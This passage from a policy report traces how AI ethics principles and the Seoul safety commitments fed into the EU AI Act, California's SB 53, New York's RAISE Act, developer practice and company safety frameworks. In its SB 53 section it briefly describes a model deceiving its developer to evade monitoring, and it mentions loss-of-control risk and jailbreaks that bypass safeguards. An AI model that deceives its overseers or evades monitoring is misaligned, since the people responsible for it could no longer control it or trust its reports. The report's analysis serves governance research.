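EU legislators attributed the postponement to late standards, delays in setting up national authorities and a heavier burden on companies than they had expected. The Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and technical standards are meant to specify how a company can meet it. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Their first standard under the Act, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still unfinished, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note it keeps up to date.

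General language may have caused delay, though not in the way Metzinger described. The experts agreed on robustness without deciding how robust a system must be. Legislators then wrote the general requirement into law, and engineers had to decide what level of robustness it required.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, also directly asked the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years. They received a delay of 16 months for one group of duties and 12 for the other. Companies could have lobbied this way without any ethics guidelines. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, still argued that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes while giving Brussels more time.

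On this evidence, the guidelines did more to prepare the AI Act than to delay it. The charge of delay may fit other places better. Smuha, the expert group's former coordinator, observed in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules. Where a government published principles and then passed no law, the principles may have served as a substitute, but they may also have been all that was politically possible.

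### Data protection law and ChatGPT

Some duties that resemble the principles have older sources. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, a month before the expert group first met. It restricted decisions made entirely by computer, gave people a right to human intervention in many of them and required impact assessments for risky uses of data. The EU therefore already had a privacy law, which helps to explain why privacy is nearly absent from the high-risk duties.

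The GDPR is also a possible source for the Act's geographical reach. The expert group had extended its guidelines from AI "made in Europe" to all AI used there, and the Act covers providers who sell in the EU wherever they are based, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But Smuha had already compared this idea to the GDPR's reach beyond Europe in 2019. The Act's drafters could have taken it from the guidelines, the GDPR or ordinary product law, which covers imports.

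Protecting the single market was another reason for the EU to legislate. The Commission wrote in its memorandum that some member states were considering their own AI rules and that differing national laws would fragment the market. A government could accept this argument whether or not it cared about AI ethics.

ChatGPT's release is the obvious alternative to the principle statements as an explanation for the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The Commission's proposal had no such chapter. Slovenia, which then chaired the meetings of EU governments, suggested an article on general-purpose AI in November 2021. But the dedicated chapter came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had shown legislators how widely people would use such models. The Future of Life Institute, which had convened the Asilomar conference, also lobbied for the Act to cover them. If the lobbying succeeded, its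 staff's conversations with legislators contributed more than the Asilomar principles did.

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models in December 2023. It requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties cannot have come from the Seoul commitments, which companies signed on 21 May 2024, the day EU governments gave the finished Act their final approval. Parliament had already proposed duties for such models in June 2023, before the Bletchley Declaration that November.

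### From Seoul to the EU code of practice

The Seoul commitments could still influence how developers carried out the new duties. The Act left those details to a code of practice and instructed the Commission's AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when organising the drafting of the code.

Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs appointed by the AI Office wrote the code. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment, and developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. The drafters published three versions before the final text of 10 July 2025. At least one of them connected the code to several of the earlier texts. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the working groups on safety, had spoken at Asilomar and helped to write the Montreal Declaration. He also led the international scientific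 report on AI safety that governments had commissioned at Bletchley.

The safety chapter of the code resembles the Seoul text closely, as does part of the California law known as SB 53:

| Seoul promise, May 2024 | EU code of practice, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Write one and give it to the AI Office; publish a summary where this is needed to manage the risks | Write one, publish it and comply with it |
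| Set thresholds for "intolerable" risk | Set criteria for acceptable risk | Describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk |
| Explain how to stay below the thresholds | Adopt and document safeguards | Describe the safeguards |
| In the extreme, do not develop or release the model | Do not go ahead if the risks are unacceptable | No such rule unless the company's own framework contains one |

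The code is stricter than the Seoul text on some points. Every signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories must also have outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. But each developer still sets its own criteria for "acceptable" risk, a term that replaces the vaguest word in the Seoul text and is no more precise.

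Companies objected mainly to the amount of work the code required and to its copyright chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that parts of the code could expose trade secrets and slow the release of models in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the whole code. Members of the European Parliament had the opposite concern, complaining that the third draft had made the assessment of several risks optional, including risks to fundamental rights.

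Meta had signed in Seoul, promising a safety framework when nobody could enforce the promise, but it refused to accept a more detailed version that regulators would use. Its objections may have been sincere, and it is still bound by the Act.

Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament, the Commission presents the code as comparable to technical standards, although only standards give a company a legal presumption of compliance. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for these models.

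The Seoul commitments probably reach the third level here, because they helped spread a procedure that EU regulators now rely on. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and the code could have been based on those.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Senator Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

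The legislators were fairly open about where the framework duty came from. In the law's findings, they wrote that major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. Supporters of soft law hope it will work this way, with companies adopting a practice until it becomes normal and a legislature then requiring it of everyone. A company has a harder time calling a duty impossible after publicly promising to do the same thing.

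It is uncertain how much the Seoul commitments contributed to SB 53. The idea of a compulsory framework in California is older than the commitments. In February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required large developers to write and follow safety protocols. Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement, and the findings of SB 53 draw on their report. Seoul may have contributed by getting more companies to commit to frameworks. By 2025, 20 companies had promised to publish them, which made the practice look like an industry norm rather than the habit of a few cautious firms.

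SB 53 is also more precise about control than the summit texts are. Its reportable incidents include loss of control of a model that results in death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The ministers in Seoul had described something similar in general terms, but California's legislators had to write it so that a company's lawyer could tell when to file a report. The signatories of the Paris Call were still putting off that work more than a year later.

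New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Of these laws, it came closest to turning the last of the Seoul promises into a duty. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the bill much closer to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

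Sponsors and governors argued with companies over both laws. Companies now have to disclose how they manage severe risks, which most leading developers had already promised to do, but neither state sets its own limit on how dangerous a released model may be. The Seoul commitments get a third-level grade in California and a weaker one in New York, where Hochul's amendments followed California's law.

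### California's Asilomar resolutions

California also provides the longest piece of copied text, though it is one of the weakest cases of influence. In August 2018 its legislature adopted ACR 215, a resolution that supports the 23 Asilomar principles as guiding values for AI and related public policy. ACR 96, from 2023, does the same and reproduces all 23 in full. Concurrent resolutions like these express the legislature's opinion but create no duties, and they do not need the governor's signature.

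The resolutions copy more words from the statements than the AI Act does. But copying a list into another non-binding text is closer to citation, the first level, so it matters where the words ended up, as well as where they came from.

The dates and sources give little support to the idea that a legislator may have later used the resolution to argue for a bill. One Asilomar principle is that people should have the right to "access, manage and control" the data they generate, and California has a law that gives consumers rights over their data. But the governor signed it in June 2018, two months before the resolution, after campaigners threatened to put a similar measure to a popular vote. SB 53 fits the Asilomar concern with catastrophic risk much better, but its findings rely on the 2025 expert report and the practice of companies.

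### UNESCO's readiness assessments

UNESCO's Recommendation led to readiness assessments, which many governments have gone through. An assessment begins when a government asks for one. A local team then answers a long questionnaire about the country's laws, society, economy, research and infrastructure, consults officials and other groups, and writes a report with recommendations. The OECD's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, describes the assessments as support for countries that apply UNESCO's Recommendation voluntarily.

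This clearly meets the third level. The fourth would require a legislature to fill a gap in its country's law because an assessment had identified it. There are few good candidates and no clear proof. Chile completed one of the first assessments, updated its national AI policy and sent an AI bill to its Congress in May 2024. That sequence is consistent with the assessment having influenced the bill. But the bill divides AI systems into unacceptable, high and lower risks, which is the structure of the EU's AI Act and does not come from UNESCO's Recommendation.

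Chile's government had also published a national AI policy in 2021, before UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation, so it was already interested in the subject. Laws are likely to be hard to trace to the assessments in other countries too, because governments volunteer to be assessed. Those planning to legislate benefit most from a free review of their laws, and some would have legislated without it. The link would be clearer if a report recommended a specific duty that the government had not planned, and that duty then appeared in a statute in recognisable words.

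## Software developers: experiments, surveys and interviews

Principles could also influence AI without any law, if the people who build it read them and make different decisions as a result. Researchers have run randomised experiments on this, but the main ones used a professional society's code of ethics rather than a multi-stakeholder statement on AI, so they are only indirect evidence about such statements.

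### An experiment with a code of ethics

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course in exchange for extra credit and paid a survey company to find 105 American developers with at least five years' experience.

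Each participant imagined having just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and, for each, chose one of two actions or "unsure". Seven scenarios came from questions that programmers had posted on an online forum, on subjects such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. The other four came from an earlier study of business students. In choosing most of the scenarios, the researchers favoured those that had divided a small pilot group, which left some room for the code to change people's answers.

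The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any scenario, among either students or professionals. Leaving out the students who had barely looked at the code did not change this result. One scenario resembled Volkswagen's "Dieselgate" scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected official tests and cut emissions only during those tests. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code would have written such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

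This result doesn't rule out a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only shifts of roughly 25 percentage points or more. In a scenario about the responsibility to report problems, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first answer, compared with 59% of the others. A real difference of that size would matter in practice, but chance could easily produce it in a sample this small.

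The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general appeal to ethics. It measured what participants said they would do, because the software engineering researchers interviewed in the pilot had been reluctant to discuss their own dilemmas.

The null result therefore applies to reading a code of ethics once, with no manager, deadline or consequences. It does not extend to rules that a reviewer checks before release or that affect promotion, because developers face consequences for ignoring them. Hagendorff overstated the finding by summarising it as evidence that the effectiveness of guidelines is "almost zero" and that they do not change the behaviour of technology professionals.

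### Replications and other experiments

Two similar studies also found no effect. In one, *Ethics in the IT Profession*, Leicester (2016) interviewed IT professionals in Wellington, New Zealand, about three short cases and gave half of them a national professional code. The two groups gave similar answers, though the sample was very small. The interviewees considered codes less useful than their organisations' own processes and guidelines.

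Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Codes of ethics in IT*, ran a larger randomised trial with 225 IT students and professionals. They presented the ACM code in a multimedia format, then asked about ethical dilemmas and participants' moral views. Again, they found no significant difference between the groups. They described the exposure as "passive" and suggested testing more active forms. The evidence that brief exposure does little is now fairly solid, but it still comes from what people say about imaginary situations.

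Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, measured what engineers built. They asked about 400 machine learning engineers, most of them from a university bootcamp, to write programs that predict people's mathematical ability from details on a job application. One group received good training data. The others received a biased sample, and some of them also received a reminder that algorithms can be biased, either alone or with a plain-language paper on how to correct the sample.

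The reminder made predictions more accurate, mostly by making them less erratic, but did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the technical advice did reduce bias, but most of those given the advice ignored it, and as a group they did worse than the engineers who had only the reminder. Good data helped most, and a third of its benefit came from engineers working harder and responding more to incentives. Cowgill and colleagues tested reminders about a single problem, not a code of ethics, but their results suggest that a principle of fairness will achieve more in a company that also pays for good data and rewards careful work.

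Requiring developers to follow a procedure may also work better than asking them to read a text. In *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, Vakkuri and Kemell (2019) evaluated RESOLVEDD, a decision-making method from business ethics. Developers who used it displayed more responsibility, even though they had no motivation of their own to use it, but this is a less concrete outcome than a safer or fairer product.

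McNamara and colleagues also found that none of the 19 students who recognised the Dieselgate story would have written the cheating software, while the other students were significantly more willing to write it. News of a scandal may influence developers more than a code of ethics does, but the researchers did not control who had heard the story, and students who follow such news may already have been more cautious.

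### What practitioners know about the principles

*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) concluded that the academic discussion of AI ethics did not seem to have affected industry yet. Developers considered ethics important in principle but unconnected to the problems they were working on.

Awareness has grown since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Participants in the early studies often did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, while those in recent ones usually did. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Repeat interviews are better evidence than a comparison of different samples, which might only show that later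 researchers recruited more interested people.

*Percepções e Desafios sobre Ética na Inteligência Artificial* (Fragoso, Silva and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 39 Brazilian practitioners in mid-2025, using a list of principles adapted from the Australian government's. Privacy and security was the best-known principle, at 82%, and 72% knew of fairness. Only 46% knew of contestability, the principle that people should be able to challenge an AI system's decision. Respondents could tick any of these principles without having read a principle statement.

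Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how many developers have read the OECD or UNESCO texts. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) notes that data on how organisations interpret and apply such principles are still limited.

In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026) studied 40,079 files in which developers tell AI coding agents how to behave, rather than relying on what developers say about themselves. The files came from 8,893 projects on the software platform GitHub. They used a language model to classify the contents and found ethics-related statements in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects. The statements mostly concerned accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability, which are also common in the published principles.

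However, these instructions mainly concerned developers and the people who maintain the software, whereas public frameworks aim to protect users and society. A team might tell an agent to explain its changes simply because this makes the code easier to maintain. The shared vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that the published principles influenced anyone.

### What stops people from applying them

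The most common complaint is that companies put other work first. In more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, responsible AI had a lower priority than the rest of AI development. Practitioners described understaffed teams and too little time for more than superficial checks. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software professionals, 14 of the 22 respondents who prioritised release deadlines said that doing so interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who prioritised satisfying investors. These are small groups, but the Brazilian respondents made similar complaints. One told Fragoso and colleagues that teaching developers about ethics was pointless if whoever was paying opposed it.

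Principles are also hard to turn into engineering decisions. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) cites a recent survey in which respondents had particular difficulty translating ethical requirements into design measures. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who ran every fairness test in a software toolkit without understanding what the tests meant. Others deleted sex from the data, which often fails because the remaining data may still reveal it. Some definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible, so even a developer who wants to follow the fairness principle has to choose one.

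Responsibility is often unclear as well. The product managers interviewed for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) relied on other teams to notice ethical problems and often left decisions to more senior managers. They saw themselves as "guardrails" for responsible use, not as gatekeepers. Engineers may also be too far from the consequences to notice a problem. Fewer than a third of the respondents to *Who Speaks for Ethics?* said they always understood how their code affected users.

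Someone who sees a problem with a product may have no authority to stop it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a position paper without survey data, calls on frontier AI developers to state publicly who can stop a deployment, rather than only recommend a delay. Companies promised in Seoul not to release a model in extreme cases, but each company still decides which of its people can invoke that promise.

### How far to trust the surveys and interviews

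Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported by practitioners, most of whom volunteered. People who agree to discuss responsible AI probably know more about it than their colleagues, so the studies may overstate awareness. They may also overstate the obstacles, because people are more comfortable blaming a deadline than admitting they don't care about the issue. Fragoso and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and social media, and nearly half of their respondents gave their job as "other", a category that included professors.

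Interviews were by far the most common method in the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, with an average of 27 participants. Only two papers reported controlled experiments, only nine included participants from Asia, and most did not focus on generative AI. The reviewers therefore called for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Findings from a bank's data science team may not apply to a company training a frontier model, where fewer people make the important decisions and the competition may be fiercer.

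Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. They therefore know the subject unusually well but also have some stake in its reputation. They still reported that many practitioners feared their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise.

### Public principles and employers' own codes

An employer can enforce a code of conduct by requiring a review, assigning staff to it or disciplining people who ignore it. A multi-stakeholder statement lacks these means of enforcement unless a company adopts it. Studies of workplace rules are therefore not evidence of the effects of the OECD or UNESCO texts unless those rules can be linked to the texts.

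Deng and colleagues found that practitioners in the United States and Britain often first learned about responsible AI from company policies and public discussion. European practitioners often cited EU law, especially on data protection. Several studies in Australia found that the government's AI Ethics Principles had shaped practitioners' awareness. These studies are the clearest sign in the review that a voluntary public text reached people who build AI, though that text came from a single government.

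Employers' rules do not reach everyone either. In the Brazilian survey, 36% of respondents had learned about AI ethics from workplace rules, and only 15% had received training on it from their company. The workplace was the main source of knowledge about AI ethics in the international survey of 100 practitioners that Fragoso and colleagues replicated.

General codes of conduct have also been slow to cover AI. The compliance company LRN found that 5% of the corporate codes it examined in 2023 addressed AI-related risks, rising to 15% in 2025, IT Brief New Zealand reported. LRN has a commercial reason to point out gaps, and companies may have separate AI policies. But the 2025 figure, six years after the OECD adopted its text, would probably be higher if public principles were quickly becoming workplace rules.

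Recent studies in the review, however, describe companies that turned voluntary guidelines into compulsory checklists and internal audits. It's uncertain how well such rules work. McNamara and colleagues cite several experiments outside software in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code of ethics, and others that found no effect. Even where an employer's code works, a public statement deserves credit only if, without it, the employer would have written a weaker code or none.

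### How principles might help staff who object

Principles could matter even if reading them changes nobody's mind. Many employees who dislike a product already know why, but need an argument that their managers will accept. If the company has publicly promised fairness, an engineer can ask whether it is keeping that promise, which is harder to dismiss than a personal objection. McNamara and colleagues note that earlier writers credited codes with giving employees a reason to decline unethical work. The McNamara experiment could not test this claim, because participants answered alone and had nobody to persuade.

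The best support for the argument comes from Deng and colleagues, who report that practitioners often cite the risk of breaking regulations to win managers' support, and that even the prospect of a law can lead companies to fund responsible AI work. The EU guidelines may have helped staff in this way, since the AI Act turned several of the guidelines' requirements into legal duties. Voluntary principles probably give staff less leverage, because a manager can ignore them with few consequences.

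Staff can also object successfully without a text to cite. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and then published its AI principles, including the pledge on weapons. The protest helped to produce these principles, and later objectors could quote the pledge until Google dropped it in 2025.

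Statements of principle are of limited use to developers who have no safe way to act on them. McNamara and colleagues recount that Volkswagen engineers objected to their managers about the emissions-cheating software but did not go to the authorities. The whistleblower channels promised in the Paris Call address this problem more directly than another list of values would, and California's SB 53 gives some employees legal protection.

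Published principles might even weaken objectors' position, if colleagues assume that a company with an ethics policy has already dealt with the problem. Some product managers in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* assumed that somebody else was handling responsible use. Researchers would need records of internal disputes, showing when staff cited a principle and whether the product changed, to find out which effect is stronger. Companies hold those records, and Deng and colleagues report that even getting access to frontline staff is difficult.

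## AI companies: audits of conduct against the commitments

Outsiders can compare what companies promised with what they have published about their own conduct, even without records of internal disputes. Most of these audits concern the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul or the promises that 16 companies made to the White House starting in 2023.

### Turning a promise into yes-or-no questions

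In July 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included having people attack the models to find flaws ("red-teaming"), reporting what the models could and could not do, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

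Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 indicators. Their treatment of one phrase, in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", illustrates the method:

1. They split the commitment containing the phrase into four questions. One was whether the company empowers its trust and safety team.
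2. They defined a pass. The company had to identify such a team, and its documents had to indicate that the team had adequate resources, authority to address risks, or both.
3. They gathered what the company itself had published by the end of 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and policies. They ignored leaks and press reports.
4. Two researchers independently gave a 1 or a 0, each with a quotation to justify it. The whole team settled any disagreements.

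Only Google and Inflection AI met this indicator. Both had made trust and safety assessments part of their preparations for launching a model, and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, but not this one. It may well have had a team with real authority, since a score of 0 means only that the researchers found no adequate document.

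Companies scored 52% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The abstract names only OpenAI as the leader, but the detailed results also list Anthropic and Microsoft at 83%. Some of the group averages do not match the scores listed for individual companies, so small differences between companies mean little. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their 480 judgments, and they blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments.

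### What company documents leave out

Judging companies by public documents can make them look worse than they are, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. The average score for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, but companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some signatories also hardly develop models of their own. Still, each indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without making theft easier.

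Relying on the same documents can also make a company look better than its conduct warrants. Wang and colleagues gave full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio to companies that make neither, which helped to raise the average for that commitment to 92%. Among the seven companies that do make them, the average was 84%. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company did other things that worked against the commitment. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platform prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation.

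A company can pass such a test while doing very little. For example, the companies had promised the White House that they would reward outsiders who find flaws, but the text did not specify which flaws. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signatures, the reward programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, and OpenAI's excluded all problems with its models. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, the privacy organisation that had helped with the OECD principles, complained that even companies that claimed to red-team thoroughly did not reveal what they tested for or what they found.

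Promises that involve a second party are easier to check, because that party knows whether the company kept them. After Bletchley, companies were supposed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test models before release. By April 2024, three of the four leading developers had reportedly not done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Even an accurate score would not show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 43%, but Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. All 16 companies report their models' capabilities, but they also do this to advertise the models. The researchers recommended that companies publish a report on each commitment within about six months of making it, describing what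 they had done to meet it, partly so that readers could tell whether anything had changed.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to audit because each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

Nine or ten of the 16 original signatories met that deadline. A March 2025 compilation by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, links to frameworks from nine of them. The count is ten if it includes xAI's February draft.

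The Midas Project (2025), a technology watchdog, applied a stricter test and found that ten of the 16 companies had missed at least one component of the promise. Meta and xAI were among the ten, even though both had published something. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Six of the original signatories had no framework for severe risks, so they were probably the ones that failed.

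Four more companies had signed by then, bringing the total to 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list it keeps online, showed this position in December 2025:

| Position | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published one after the summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
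| Published none | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Twelve of the 20 had therefore done what they promised, at least in form. Of the original signatories that had produced nothing by February, none had fully caught up by December, though IBM and Samsung had made partial efforts. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) pointed out that all three Chinese signatories had defaulted. Companies from France, the United States and the United Arab Emirates had defaulted too.

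Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and Mistral still had not published frameworks in the summer of 2026. Mistral signed the EU's code of practice, however, so it may have given regulators a framework privately. That would satisfy the code but not the promise made in Seoul.

### What the frameworks contain

In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the organisation recorded which elements appear in each of the 12 frameworks. Several correspond to promises in the Seoul text:

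| Element | Number of frameworks | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Half of the frameworks had conditions for halting both release and development, and only Cohere's had neither. A framework without a capability threshold does not necessarily break the promise, because the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimated risk. Under the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), people should still be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

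That is difficult in practice, partly because companies measure danger against different baselines. For biological weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the harm with a world that has no generative AI. Meta's threshold applies only if the model would "uniquely" enable an attack. If a rival's model already gave dangerous help, a new Meta model with the same ability might stay below Meta's threshold because its help would not be unique, but it could still cross OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's.

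*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median for measures against loss of control was 6%. Every company scored below 25% for defining its acceptable level of risk in terms an outsider could verify.

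The researchers work for SaferAI, which signed the Paris Call and wants stricter risk management. They chose a demanding benchmark, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where methods such as internal audits already exist in other industries, so a lack of suitable methods explains only some of the low scores.

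Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents rather than their behaviour. The Emirati company G42 received 90% for promising annual external audits, while Google DeepMind and Meta received 10% each. A company may find it easier to make ambitious promises if its models are unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold soon.

### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers a wider range of conduct. The institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June, from public sources and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators as evidence and deciding for themselves how to weight them.

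| Company | Seoul signatory | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (Google) | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | Yes | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | Yes | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F | 0.47 | F |
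| Mistral | Yes | F | 0.33 | F |

The four highest-scoring companies all signed the Seoul commitments. Among the rest, signatories did not score clearly higher than non-signatories. Z.ai, which signed, scored almost the same as Alibaba Cloud, which did not, and DeepSeek, another non-signatory, scored higher than Mistral, which signed. Two non-signatories are too few for a reliable comparison, and the top four differ from the rest in wealth, staff and public scrutiny. But if signing by itself had a large effect on conduct, Mistral and xAI should probably have scored higher.

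Between the winter and summer editions of the Future of Life Institute's assessment, four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose. No company got higher than a D+ for "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

The grades partly reflect the graders' views. The institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, chose the panel and keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed. The panel also used absolute standards, so a company could do everything it promised in Seoul and still get a poor grade. The index is therefore better evidence of which companies take more precautions than of which ones kept their commitments.

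### The first Hiroshima reports

The G7's code of conduct had no signatories to audit, but the OECD later set up a system through which companies can report how they apply it. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), submitted that April, was one of the first reports. Microsoft described the submission as fulfilling a voluntary commitment, so the code led to at least one document that would not otherwise exist.

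The opening question is how a company defines and classifies risks, including "unreasonable risks". The answers can show outsiders how each company thinks, but the reports are hard to compare because each company decides what counts as unreasonable.

Microsoft also noted a "significant overlap" among the frameworks it has to deal with, all of which expect measures such as risk assessment and incident reporting. A company can therefore run one safety programme and describe it in several reports, which saves effort but makes it very hard to tell which framework, if any, led the company to create the programme.

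### Which frameworks came from Seoul

Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks well before the Seoul summit, and Google DeepMind published its own shortly before it. The Seoul text borrowed from all three, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*. The UK government acknowledged that some companies already had frameworks when it announced that companies would publish them "where they have not done so already".

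Microsoft is the clearest case of a company that acted because of the commitments. The first version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) came out in the month of the deadline and traces its "genesis" to the promises made in Seoul. Companies have some reason to flatter the governments they make promises to, but the date supports Microsoft's explanation.

Cohere also dated its framework February 2025, and Meta, G42 and Amazon published theirs shortly before the summit opened. Five companies are unlikely to have finished at almost the same time by chance, so the deadline almost certainly affected when they published, and probably whether some published at all.

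Some of the companies might have written a framework eventually even without the Seoul summit. Anthropic recalled in its post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had hoped from the start that rivals would copy its policy in a "race to the top". Legislators in California had proposed compulsory safety protocols before the summit. Without Seoul there would probably have been fewer frameworks in 2025, but it is hard to estimate how many fewer there would be today, because the EU and California now require them.

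Microsoft's later changes seem to have more to do with the law. In 2025 it tracked three dangerous capabilities: help with biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, both of which the EU's code of practice requires companies to assess. Microsoft now also tests every model that falls under the EU, California or New York laws on frontier AI. It still says the framework originated in the Seoul commitments, and still promises to pause development and release if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

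### Promises that became weaker

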